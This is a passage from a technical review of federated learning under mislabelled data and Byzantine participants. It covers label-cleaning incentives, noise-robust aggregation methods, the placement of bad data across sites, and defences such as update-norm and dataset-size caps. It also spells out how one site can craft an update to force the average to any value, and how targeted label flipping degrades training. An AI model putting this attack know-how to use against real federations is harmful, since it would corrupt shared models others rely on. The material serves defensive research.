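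Suppose that accuracy falls by $\kappa$ for each unit of average error. If site $k$ lowers its error rate by a small amount $h$, the average falls by $h\,n_k/n$, which is worth $b_k\kappa h\,n_k/n$ to the site. The correction costs $n_k h/x_k$. The site stops cleaning when the two are equal, at

$$x_k = \frac{n}{\kappa\, b_k}, \qquad\text{whereas the best rate for all sites together is}\qquad x^* = \frac{n}{\kappa \sum_j b_j} .$$

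The sum appears in the second formula because every site gains from a better shared model. If ten administrators value accuracy equally, each one stops cleaning at ten times the error rate that would be best for the group. If that rate is 0.5%, each stops at 5%, and one who starts with 3% corrects nothing. The size of the archive cancels out, so the owner of a large archive has no more reason to clean each label than the owner of a small one.

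Yan and colleagues prove that this equilibrium never gives a more accurate model than the joint optimum. The loss grew as the initial labels became noisier in their simulations. In the best joint plan, the sites with the highest error rates clean their labels down to a common threshold and the rest do nothing. That plan depends on their finding that only the average matters, which the CIFAR-100 results make doubtful. Their model also gives administrators no private reason to correct labels, though a mail administrator who used the same labels to train a local filter would have one.

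### Giving less weight to sites with bad labels

Most of the technical remedies are automated. One approach changes the weight each site's model gets in the average, without changing the labels. In the method of Stripelis and colleagues, each site sets aside 5% of its examples from every class. In each round, the server sends every site's model to the other sites, which test it on their reserved examples. For each model, the server combines the results into one accuracy per class, then uses the geometric mean of these accuracies instead of dataset size as the site's weight.

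The geometric mean heavily penalises failure on a single class. A model with accuracies of 76%, 84% and 0% on three classes has an ordinary mean of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.086, even after the method replaces the zero with 0.001 to avoid a score of zero. When five of ten equal sites had scrambled labels, the weighted federation came close to a federation of only the five good sites. When the three largest sites labelled all their airplanes as birds, weighting did better than leaving those sites out, because their labels for the other nine classes were still right.

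The method relies on sites reporting test results truthfully and on all sites having similar data. Stripelis and colleagues tested it only on sites with similar data. An organisation whose mail differs from everyone else's could have perfect labels and still get a low score.

*Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (Tsouvalas, Saeed and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that needs less computation, for use on weak devices. Each site computes a confidence score for every example in a single round. The server uses these scores to estimate the site's error rate, then multiplies the site's usual weight by one minus that rate. For the administrator who mislabels 20% of an archive, this reduces a weight of 10% to about 8.2% after rescaling. The wrong labels' share of the average falls only from 2% to 1.6%, so the adjustment makes little difference when one site in ten is moderately careless.

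### Finding wrong labels by their loss

Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. The most common, small-loss filtering, relies on the model learning general patterns before it memorises exceptions. Partway through training, the model therefore gives correct labels a high probability and wrong ones a low probability. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its recorded label, so the method keeps examples with low losses and treats those with high losses as probably mislabelled. A common way to separate the two groups is to fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses and assign each example to one of them.

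The shared model can also supply replacement labels. Tsouvalas and colleagues describe FedCorr, an influential method from 2022, as using the losses to find clean examples, training a model on them and relabelling the rest with its predictions. This works as long as the model is right more often than the labels it replaces. In the two runs of Zhong and colleagues with about 28% and 30% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, FedCorr's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 69.5%, while that of plain averaging barely changed. They attribute the drop to FedCorr struggling to identify clean sites once these are a minority. When labelling errors followed a fixed pattern of confusion between classes and 60% of sites had 30% of their labels wrong, FedCorr reached only 39.4%, against 68.9% for plain averaging.

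*FedCova* tries to keep a site's labelling mistakes out of the classifier used to check its labels. Each site describes every class by how the network's internal features vary together, and the server combines these descriptions into a classifier. Before a site checks its labels, the method subtracts that site's contribution, which leaves a classifier built only from the other sites' data. The site then changes a label if this classifier predicts a different class with enough confidence. With 70% of labels wrong at 60% of the sites, the full method reached 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.9% without relabelling and 52.9% for plain averaging. Most of the gain therefore came from the method's training objective, which does not force the network to match each label exactly. The relabelling step can work only if other sites have examples of the same class with better labels.

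In *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) train clean and noisy sites differently. After 30 ordinary rounds, each site sends the server its average loss for every class, and the server divides the sites into a cleaner and a noisier group. The cleaner sites continue as before. At the noisier sites, each example gets an adjustable set of class probabilities, starting at the recorded label. Training moves these probabilities towards the model's predictions, while a penalty limits how far they move from that label. Training also makes the model's predictions more confident, but this part skips the 20% of examples with the highest loss in each batch.

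### Android malware

In 2026, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, in *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, applied these ideas to a problem close to spam filtering. Their data were 78,137 Android apps, labelled as malware or harmless. They trained on apps released before 2016 and tested on later ones, as a real detector would have to work. Their method, Fed-RoSeC, has four main stages:

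1. All sites train together for some rounds, and the server compares their latest models with one another.
2. The server groups sites with similar models and decides which groups to trust.
3. The trusted sites retrain the shared model. Each suspicious site relabels only the examples with the highest losses, with a cut-off meant to limit mistaken relabelling to 5%, and it rejoins training if its data now look clean.
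4. Sites that still look bad take all their labels from the shared model, and everyone trains together with plain FedAvg.

In one test, 40% of the sites deliberately reversed all their labels and another 30% had half of their labels wrong by accident, so 55% of all labels were wrong. Fed-RoSeC reduced this share to below 10%. FedCorr increased it because it changed correct labels to match the wrong majority. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, FedCorr did better than plain FedAvg and about as well as Fed-RoSeC.

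With only two classes, no method can tell from the labels alone which labels are correct once most of them are wrong. Fed-RoSeC therefore assumes that honest sites produce more varied updates than coordinated attackers do. This assumption is less useful against accidental errors, which also vary from site to site. The method can also miss moderate carelessness, as Augello and colleagues observed that sites with 10% to 20% of their labels wrong tended to be grouped with honest ones. An administrator who mislabelled 2,000 of 10,000 messages would probably go unnoticed, leaving dilution as the only protection.

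### Comparing labels with similar examples

Some methods find wrong labels by comparing each example with similar ones instead of using its loss. Tsouvalas and colleagues convert each example into a list of features with a network already trained without labels. For each example, the site finds the nearest neighbours in its own data and replaces the label if most of them have a different one. This happens before collaborative training starts, so no model has yet memorised the wrong labels. The check works for scattered errors but not for consistent ones. If an administrator marks every newsletter as spam, a newsletter's neighbours are also newsletters marked as spam, so the check misses the error.

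Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, use clusters instead of neighbours. The sites first train a network together without any labels, by rewarding it for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image. Each site then groups its images into clusters and calculates, for every class $c$, the share $\beta_{c,g}$ of that class in each cluster $g$. If $\gamma_{i,g}$ is the degree to which example $i$ belongs to cluster $g$ and $y_i$ is its recorded label, its score is

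$$s_i = \sum_g \beta_{y_i,g}\,\gamma_{i,g} .$$

Suppose 80% of a site's spam is in cluster A and 20% in cluster B, and its legitimate mail is 5% in A, 15% in B and 80% in C. A message that belongs 90% to A and 10% to B scores 0.74 if its label is "spam" and 0.06 if its label is "legitimate". The method treats low-scoring examples as probably mislabelled. For these, it learns a noise transition matrix at each site, which converts the model's prediction into the label the site would probably have recorded.

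### Why correct labels get thrown out

All these checks can reject good labels, because the loss measures how far a label is from the model's current prediction, not whether the label is right. Suppose the model gives an unusual but legitimate invoice a spam probability of 80%. With the correct label, "legitimate", its loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. An ordinary spam message wrongly labelled "legitimate" has the same loss if the model also gives it a spam probability of 80%.

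If an archive has 500 wrong labels and 300 correctly labelled messages of an unusual kind, and a filter removes all 800, more than a third of the removed messages were correctly labelled. The model then cannot learn the unusual kind, so these messages still have high losses at the next check. Meanwhile, the losses on wrong labels fall as the model memorises them, and the filter begins to keep them. Wen and colleagues point out both errors. They add that the problem is worse in federations when the mix of classes differs between sites, because a class that is rare at one site has high losses there whether or not its labels are right.

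Jiang and colleagues reduce this effect by adjusting the model's scores for how common each class is at the site. This helps with rare classes but not with rare kinds of example within a common class, such as invoices within legitimate mail. The cluster score has a similar weakness. If invoices form their own cluster and make up a tenth of a site's legitimate mail, a correctly labelled invoice scores only about 0.1. A newsletter wrongly labelled as spam gets the same score if newsletters make up a tenth of the site's mail labelled as spam.

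### Gains over plain averaging

The table compares FedAvg with several of these methods. The figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly, except for the news articles, where they are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Study | Data and wrong labels | FedAvg | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 40% random errors at each of ten sites | 42.6 | 63.3 |
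| Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50% random errors at 40% of sites | 72.4 | 86.5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 70% random errors at 80% of sites | 22.3 | 65.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random errors rising from 0% to 40% across 100 sites | 63.0 | 71.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random errors rising from 0% to 80% across 100 sites | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | News articles, random errors rising from 0% to 40% across 100 sites | 63.1 | 63.0 |

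The gains are largest when most sites are bad. On text, the closest case to email, the method of Jiang and colleagues did slightly worse than plain averaging in three of four tests. FedProx, a simple variant of FedAvg that keeps each site's model close to the shared one, had the best overall results on text.

Complicated methods can also do worse than plain averaging, as FedCorr did in the test by Wen and colleagues in the first row, where it reached only 35.8%. Symmetric cross-entropy, a small change to the loss function that limits the influence of labels the model finds very unlikely, reached 59.2% without trying to identify any wrong labels. This much simpler method achieved most of the gain from *FedRG*.

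The results also depend heavily on the set-up. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs, about 39% of them mislabelled, Zhong and colleagues report 41.1% accuracy for FedAvg and 61.4% for their method. Jiang and colleagues report 69.3% for FedAvg on the same dataset, but they divided the images among the sites at random and started from a network already trained on other photographs. Their own method scored only 2.6 points higher than FedAvg.

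### Errors made by real people

Experiments with random label errors may overstate the harm of honest mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also trained on a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, with 40% of the labels wrong. When all sites had similar images, FedAvg still classified 87.3% of test images correctly, and their method 87.8%. When sites had different mixes of classes, FedAvg reached 73.4%, compared with 63.0% with artificial errors under the same conditions, even though only about 20% of the artificial labels were wrong. Tsouvalas and colleagues' methods likewise brought smaller gains on human-labelled images. They improved recognition by 22% on average when 60% of labels were artificially wrong, but by only 4.8% or 9% on human labels (the paper gives both figures).

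Apart from the artificial errors in the medical images that Tsouvalas and colleagues used, these mistakes are real, but none of them arose in a real federation. Jiang and colleagues distributed the human labels among simulated sites, so no site's errors reflect the habits of one administrator. The labels in Clothing1M came from the text around the photographs on shopping websites. Field evidence is thin, and none of these studies describes a working federation, such as a network of hospitals, in which someone discovered that one site's labels were faulty and measured the effect on the shared model. Such a discovery would normally have to start with the site rechecking its own labels.

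## The same bad data in one site or spread over many

There is no field evidence on whether it matters if one administrator makes all the mistakes or many administrators each make some, so the question has to be settled by simulation. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly. It gave the same number of altered images either to one site out of 50 or to as many as 45 sites. Averaging contained most of the damage from a single site. When the altered images were spread over 45 sites, the shared model did worse than one trained on all the data in one place.

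### Altered 9s at 50 sites

Sabella and colleagues used the 60,000 training images of MNIST, roughly 6,000 for each digit. They altered the 9s with a generative network, which can turn an image into a list of numbers and back again. They blended the list for a 9 with the list for a random 4 and turned the blend into a new image. At a blending strength of 0.95, the new image looks like a 4 but keeps the label 9, so this feature perturbation has nearly the same effect as labelling 4s as 9s. The main results use 0.95 because the damage was much smaller at 0.5.

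They altered between 10% and 90% of the 9s and distributed the 9s among 50 sites in two ways. In the concentrated version, one site received all the altered 9s and the other 49 divided the good ones equally. In the spread version, every site received the same number of 9s, but some received only altered ones. With 90% of the 9s altered, for example, 45 sites in the spread version had only altered 9s and five had only good ones. In both versions, the other digits were unaltered and divided equally among all 50 sites.

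Each version ran with a server, where all 50 sites took part in every round, and in a peer-to-peer network without one, where a few hub sites had many links and most sites had only one. The altered 9s went to the most central site in the concentrated version and to the 45 most central in the spread version. Sites trained a small image-recognition network for up to five passes over their own data per round, for up to 1,000 rounds.

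The results are F1 scores. If the model recognises $R$ images of a digit, misses $M$ and mistakes $W$ images of other digits for it, the digit's F1 score is $2R/(2R+M+W)$. For the same division of images, the table compares the scores when 90% of the 9s are altered with the scores when no images are altered.

| Training | Sites with altered 9s | 4s, clean data | 4s, altered 9s | 9s, clean data | 9s, altered 9s |
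|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | n/a | 0.991 | 0.837 | 0.980 | 0.831 |
| With a server | 1 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| With a server | 45 | 0.992 | 0.666 | 0.985 | 0.790 |
| No server | 1 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| No server | 45 | 0.989 | 0.640 | 0.982 | 0.758 |

Concentrating the altered images at one site lowered scores by at most nine points on either digit, while spreading them over many sites lowered scores by 20 to 35 points. The scores come from the best round of each run, which a real federation usually could not identify.

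### Why the 4s suffered more than the 9s

In the spread version, scores fell more for the 4s than for the 9s, even though nobody had altered the 4s at any site. Sabella and colleagues suggest that the altered images may have helped the model to generalise about 9s. A simpler explanation that also fits the scores is that the altered 9s taught the model to label some 4-shaped images as 9s, so it mistook real 4s for 9s. Real 9s remained easy to recognise because no 9-shaped images carried a different label.

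Suppose the model mistook half of the test 4s for 9s and made no other errors. With 1,000 test images of each digit, it would recognise 500 of the 4s, for an F1 score of 0.667. It would recognise all 1,000 of the 9s but also label 500 of the 4s as 9s, for an F1 score of 0.8. The reported scores with a server are 0.666 and 0.790, so this one kind of mistake could account for nearly all of the drop in both scores.

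Overall accuracy fell by no more than ten percentage points, even when the bad data was spread over many sites that trained without a server. This is weak evidence of robustness, because about a tenth of the test images are 4s, so a model that misread every 4 would lose only about ten points.

### Where the weight was

In the concentrated version, the bad site had 5,400 altered 9s, which looked like 4s, and 1,080 good images of other digits. It held 6,480 of the 60,000 images, so its weight was about 11%, even though it had 90% of the 9s. The other sites, with 89% of the weight, had real 4s and no conflicting altered 9s. In the spread version, every site had a weight of 2%, so the 45 bad sites together had 90%. Each bad site had 120 real 4s and 120 altered 9s.

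These weights explain the gap between 0.952 and 0.666 only because sites trained for several passes between averages. A single local step per round amounts to pooled training, so moving images from one site to another would change nothing.

This is probably because a site's data stop changing its model once the model fits them. After the bad site's model has learned to classify 4-shaped images as 9s, thousands more altered images add little. The server receives one model that misclassifies 4s, and that model has a weight of 11% however many images caused the error.

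A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each site's model learned exactly what share of the site's 4-shaped images had the label 9, and that averaging the models simply averaged these shares:

- In the concentrated version, the bad site's share is 5,400 out of 5,520, or 98%, and every other site's is zero. With a weight of 11% for the bad site, the average is about 11%.
- In the spread version, the share is 50% at 45 sites and zero at five, so the average is 45%.
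- In the pooled data, 5,400 of 11,400 4-shaped images have the label 9, or 47%.

The average stays far below half only when one site has all the altered images. The calculation predicts similar results for the spread version and pooling, so it is too crude to explain why the spread version did clearly worse.

Federated averaging can therefore protect against one site's errors better than pooling. The score for the 4s was 0.952 with it and 0.837 with pooling. Sabella and colleagues warn that this does not prove that collaborative training is more robust in general. Averaging also limits the influence of one site's good data. In the runs with unaltered data, giving 90% of the 9s to one site lowered the score for 9s slightly, from 0.985 to 0.976 with a server. If that site had been the only one with correctly labelled 9s, its 5,400 images would still have had only 11% of the weight.

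### More clean sites, or more concentration?

Sabella and colleagues conclude that the same amount of bad data does more harm when many sites have it. But their two versions also differed in the number of sites with no bad data, which was 49 in the concentrated version and only five in the spread version. The weight of these clean sites could explain the result without concentration having any effect of its own.

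The runs with fewer altered images do not separate the two explanations, because in the spread version the percentage of altered 9s also sets the number of bad sites, from five at 10% to 25 at 50%. A better test would keep the number of altered images fixed and divide them among five, ten or 25 sites. Another would give every site the same mixture of 108 altered and 12 good 9s, which would spread the errors as widely as possible and leave no clean site.

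The placement of errors does not always seem to matter. In the five-site test of Yan and colleagues, only the average error rate mattered. Every site still had a large majority of correct labels for each digit, so even the worst one probably learned mostly the right pattern. In the experiment of Sabella and colleagues, the bad sites had no correctly labelled 9s, and their 4-shaped images were at best evenly divided between the two labels. The average error rate may therefore predict the damage unless local training turns errors into a wrong rule at individual sites.

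In the concentrated case, one of the ten mail administrators marks a huge stack of invoices as spam while the other nine file theirs correctly. In the spread case, nine administrators each mark some of their invoices as spam and the tenth makes no mistakes, though the total number of mislabelled invoices could be the same.

### Hubs and neighbours

Which site has the bad data matters only when there is no server, because a server combines all the models in one step. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) treats the choice of which sites to corrupt as part of an attack that uses manipulated updates.

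In *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) show that a site's long-run influence is proportional to its number of links plus one, if every site gives itself and each neighbour equal weight and takes one local step per round. In their example network of 30 sites and 56 links, a hub with 18 links had an influence of 19/142, or 13.4%, and a site with two links had 3/142, or 2.1%. If all sites were linked to one another, each would have 3.3%. When only one site had examples of a digit, the network learned that digit faster if the site was the hub than if it was on the edge.

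This also means that the spread version was slightly harder without a server than with one. The five clean sites were the least central, presumably with one link each, so by this formula their combined influence was about 7% rather than 10%. The score for the 4s was lower without a server (0.640 against 0.666), but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

The good result with the bad data concentrated in one site is harder to explain. Sabella and colleagues attribute it to averaging, which they believe prevents any single site, however central, from having disproportionate influence. But sites in their network weighted each model by dataset size. The hub had 6,480 images and every other site about 1,092, so a site whose only link led to the hub gave the hub's model 86% of the weight in its own average. Under the general formula of Palmieri and colleagues, a site's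 influence with these weights is proportional to its dataset size multiplied by the total data in its neighbourhood, including its own. A hub with 12 of the network's 49 links would have an influence of about 35%, more than three times its share of the data.

With one local step per round, that influence would make concentrating the bad data at the hub worse than spreading it. Weighted by influence, nearly four fifths of the network's 4-shaped images would be labelled 9, enough to make even an ideal classifier misread 4s, compared with about half in the spread version. In the experiment, concentration did less damage than spreading, probably because the 49 clean sites retrained on their own 4s for several passes after each average, correcting much of the hub's error. The small damage is therefore evidence about averaging combined with long local training rather than about a small weight alone.

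In the spread version, sites with at least one clean neighbour scored higher on 4s than the network as a whole. Each bad site had equal numbers of real 4s and altered 9s that looked like them, so its own data did not clearly favour either label for 4-shaped images. A model from a clean neighbour, trained only on real 4s and real 9s, could shift the site towards the correct label. Sabella and colleagues show this for one simulated network and infer that denser networks may be more robust if only some sites have bad data.

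Adding links also has a drawback, however. In simulations with 100 sites, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that when only poorly connected sites had certain classes, the other sites learned those classes better in networks with fewer links. Averaging with more partners dilutes a site's rare but correct knowledge as well as its mistakes. Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, tested networks of 33 sites on five datasets and found that knowledge from unusual data at one site spread less well than knowledge from common data, and less still when that site had fewer links. Giving well-connected neighbours more weight helped this knowledge spread, but would presumably also spread the mistakes of well-connected sites further.

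Influence also weakens with distance. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how one site's training data affect other sites. It compares the effect to ripples in water, with a strength that depends partly on the site's position. Errors can still travel far when many sites have them. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), wrong labels at 25, 47 (half of the sites with data) or 70 sites gradually corrupted the models of sites several links away.

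### Cases where concentration does more harm

Sabella and colleagues tested a single bad site under favourable conditions. They used one small, easy dataset and one pair of similar digits, and all sites had equal shares of clean data for the other eight digits. They say that concentration helps regardless of a site's position, but they tested only the most central site. The bad site also trained as instructed and did not try to do harm.

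Every site also had its own real 4s, so the 49 clean sites could correct the bad one. Suppose instead that ten mail administrators have 10,000 legitimate invoices between them, and that the 1,000 in Finnish all belong to one administrator. If the administrators mark 900 invoices as spam, spread evenly over all languages, 91% of the labels in each language are still right. If the administrator with the Finnish invoices makes all 900 mistakes on them, 90% of the Finnish labels are wrong, and no other site has Finnish invoices to correct the filter. The overall error rate is 9% in both cases, but only the second teaches the filter to block Finnish invoices.

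Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested image data in *FedNoisy*, a benchmark for training with wrong labels. They found that, at a similar overall error rate, uneven error rates across sites were harder to cope with than even ones when the sites had different mixes of data, but not when all sites had similar data.

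## Bad data and bad updates: when the harm is bounded

In the experiments described so far, the sites with bad data still trained as instructed, so even the worst data affected the shared model only through the update that the training software computed from it. A site can also send numbers that did not come from training. Its weight in the average then no longer limits its influence, and whoever controls one site out of ten can give the shared model any values they choose.

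### How one site can dictate the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in a few lines. Suppose that the server combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, as any weighted mean does, and that an attacker at site $n$ wants the result to be $U$. The attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

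When the server multiplies the attacker's update by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other updates, the other updates cancel and only $U$ remains. In the example of the ten estimates, where nine sites report 50, an attacker who wants a mean of 80 sends $10 \times 80 - 9 \times 50 = 350$. With 99 honest sites, the attacker would have to send 3,050. Adding honest sites therefore makes the attacker send a larger number but does not reduce the harm.

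The proof has three premises:

1. The attacker can send numbers of any size.
2. The attacker knows what the other sites send.
3. The server applies its weights without checking the updates. It could stop the attack by setting the bad site's weight to zero, but it would first have to find out which site is bad.

The attack does not depend much on the second premise. An attacker who wrongly guesses that the others report 52 sends 332, and the mean is 78.2 instead of the intended 80. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model needs no knowledge of the other sites, because any enormous update will do. The proof does fail, however, without the first premise.

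### What honest training rules out

A site that trains on its data can send only updates that some dataset could produce, which rules out many updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no data can make it 50. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network. Someone who can alter only the images therefore has much less freedom than someone who can alter the update.

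The limits are even stricter for the spam filter. By the earlier calculation, an administrator who mislabels all of one archive out of ten equal ones shifts the averaged gradient by at most 0.1 in any round. Each message's gradient also shrinks as the filter's prediction approaches the message's label, whereas an invented update can be as large in the last round as in the first.

### Data that imitates a bad update

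These limits disappear if the data can take any value and the model responds in proportion. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised training, in which each participant keeps their own model and a penalty holds it close to a common one. They assume that the losses are convex and that anyone who supplies enough data ends up with the personal model they prefer. Then, if an attacker can move the common model to some target by sending invented updates that converge, a single fixed dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. In the estimation example, a large enough set of readings of 350 would have the same effect as sending 350.

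Farhadkhani and colleagues attack a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the personal and common models, so a more distant personal model pulls the common model harder. As a simple protection, they also tested a penalty that grows in proportion to the distance. This caps each participant's pull, however extreme their data, and the attacker could no longer move the common model at will.

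For neural networks, the harm that bad data can do depends on whether the attacker can change the data during training. Bouaziz and colleagues started with a malicious update and searched for images whose gradient came as close to it as possible. By repeating this at every step, they reduced an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned. Sending the malicious updates directly was more effective overall.

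In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) gave the attacker even less freedom, allowing it to change only a limited number of labels per round and none of the images. For each image it controlled, the attacker calculated which wrong label would most oppose the honest gradient, then flipped the labels that did the most damage. Changing 5% of all labels could be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable, while random flips generally did less harm.

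For the same total number of wrong labels, an attacker who could choose among more images usually did more damage. When the attacker had access to only a small share of the images, flipping more of their labels had little effect. This is reassuring for the ten mail administrators, since each controls only a tenth of the labels. Both attacks also assume that the attacker sees the current model and prepares new poison in every round, which a careless administrator does not do.

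### Poisoned phones

In production systems, unlike in Blanchard and colleagues' setting, a bad device rarely takes part. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 devices, with the server picking 25 or 50 of them in each round. They compared data poisoning with model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Because breaking in is harder, they assumed that an attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of devices and the updates of at most 0.01%.

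The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that they report for plain averaging on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and shopping records (Purchase).

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of devices poison data | 0.01% of devices poison updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

On all three datasets, devices that sent invented updates did more harm than ten times as many devices with poisoned data. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, however, because the paper's detailed analysis gives the opposite order, with losses of about five points for poisoned data and two for poisoned updates.

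Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to earlier claims that it cannot cope with even one bad device. They attribute this to sampling, since most rounds include no bad device. Their results do not contradict the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, which concerns a bad device that takes part in the round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that the model stops learning once the server picks a single device that sends the kind of update covered by the proof.

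The reported accuracy doesn't show this collapse because it comes from the best round of each run. With 50 devices per round and 0.01% of them bad, a bad device turns up about once every 200 rounds, and the FEMNIST runs lasted 500. The model may therefore have reached much of its 73.4% accuracy before the first bad update. A company that kept training would be left with the ruined model unless it had saved an earlier one.

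Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 institutions that all took part in every round. Customers who poisoned their institution's data with wrong labels had no effect on plain averaging, whether they were spread evenly or concentrated at a few institutions. If all the bad customers belong to one of 50 equal institutions, that institution has a weight of 2%, compared with 10% for the careless mail administrator. The researchers did not test institutions that send invented updates. They considered such an attack impractical because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software.

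### A cap on the size of updates

The cheapest protection against invented updates is to limit their length. The server chooses a threshold $\tau$ and shrinks any longer update to that length, keeping its direction:

$$u \;\longrightarrow\; u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\right).$$

After this step, an honest update and the bad one that replaces it both have length at most $\tau$, so they differ by at most $2\tau$. A site with weight $p$ can therefore shift the average by at most $2p\tau$ in a round. This is the earlier dilution bound with $A = 2\tau$, and it now holds for any update a site sends.

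Suppose the shared estimate is 50, and an attacker asks for a change of 300 in every round. If each site's change is capped at 10, the first round moves the estimate by 1 instead of 30. If each of the nine honest sites then proposes a change of half the distance back to 50 in every round, the estimate settles at about 52.2.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the cap against attackers who knew its value, $\tau$, and sent updates of exactly that length. When up to 1% of devices were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, about as little as with more complicated robust aggregators. In a longer, 5,000-round test with 0.1% of devices poisoning updates, accuracy fell by less than five points. The cap did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack, and it takes about as long to compute as averaging.

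A high cap on update size lets attackers change the model more, while a low one also shrinks the updates of honest sites, particularly those whose data differ most from the rest. The server must also be able to measure each update separately, which secure aggregation makes difficult.

### A cap on the size of datasets

Data poisoners can gain influence by claiming more data. The attackers in these experiments pooled the data from all their devices, flipped the labels and added slightly altered copies, until each device trained on 20,000 to 50,000 examples, compared with roughly 20 to 50 on an ordinary device. Training on more mislabelled data made their updates larger in norm and more harmful. Where the server weights updates by dataset size, a larger dataset also gives the attackers' updates more weight.

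Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting how much data each device may contribute. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoned datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size had a negligible effect as long as no more than 1% of devices were compromised. They suggest 100 times the average size as a realistic upper limit for a poisoned dataset.

That limit would be far too generous for ten mail administrators. If nine of them held 10,000 messages each and the tenth claimed a million, the tenth would have 92% of the weight. A cap of 20,000 messages would reduce that to 18%. It would also halve the weight of the administrator with 50,000 messages in the earlier example, from 36% to 18%, even if all their labels were right. The cap also doesn't restrain someone who sends invented updates, because they can offset a lower weight by sending larger numbers.

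### When the assumptions change

The reassuring results depend on how many devices an attacker can corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues based their percentages on surveys and discussions with experts, and assumed the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. For a keyboard app on a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap device, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, not counting the expense of breaking into them and keeping the malicious software working.

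They also studied only untargeted attacks, which aim to reduce overall accuracy. They acknowledge that, even in federations with state-of-the-art defences, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested harsher conditions in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. A substantial minority of sites were malicious, and all sites took part in every round, so sampling gave no protection. The table shows averages over several attacks, two training procedures and two ways of dividing the data. Some attacks in the poisoned-data rows also manipulated the updates.

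| Measure (%) | MNIST, plain mean | MNIST, capped updates | CIFAR-10, plain mean | CIFAR-10, capped updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under manipulated updates | 62.4 | 77.9 | 57.2 | 65.4 |
| Accuracy under poisoned data | 89.6 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 70.8 |
| Success of the attacker's chosen errors, poisoned data | 76.7 | 75.6 | 57.9 | 54.5 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across all defences. The benchmark results support the finding by Shejwalkar and colleagues that manipulated updates reduce overall accuracy more than poisoned data does, but not their conclusion that a cap on updates is enough once many sites are bad. The cap recovered about half of the accuracy lost to manipulated updates and hardly reduced the attackers' success in causing the errors they chose.

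Zhang and colleagues varied the number of bad sites from 5 to 24 out of 50, using a selection of the strongest attacks and defences. Across that range, accuracy under the three strongest update attacks fell by 15% to 35%. Poisoned data left accuracy almost unchanged, but the models made the attackers' chosen errors more often.

### How bad updates hurt performance on new examples

Invented updates can do more harm than poisoned data, even when a robust aggregator replaces the mean. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proved this for generalisation, which is how closely a model's performance on new examples matches its performance on the training data. Earlier theory had found both attacks about equally harmful to performance on the training data, although invented updates did more harm in experiments on new examples.

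The proof uses stability, which is how much the model's loss changes when one example at one honest site is replaced and the training is repeated. If the loss stays nearly the same on every possible input, the model does not depend much on any one example, and it should do about as well on new examples as on the ones it was trained on.

Let $f$ of the $n$ sites be bad. The server uses an aggregator that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best with one another. For convex losses, the bad sites add an amount of instability that grows, apart from constants and a factor that both cases share, like

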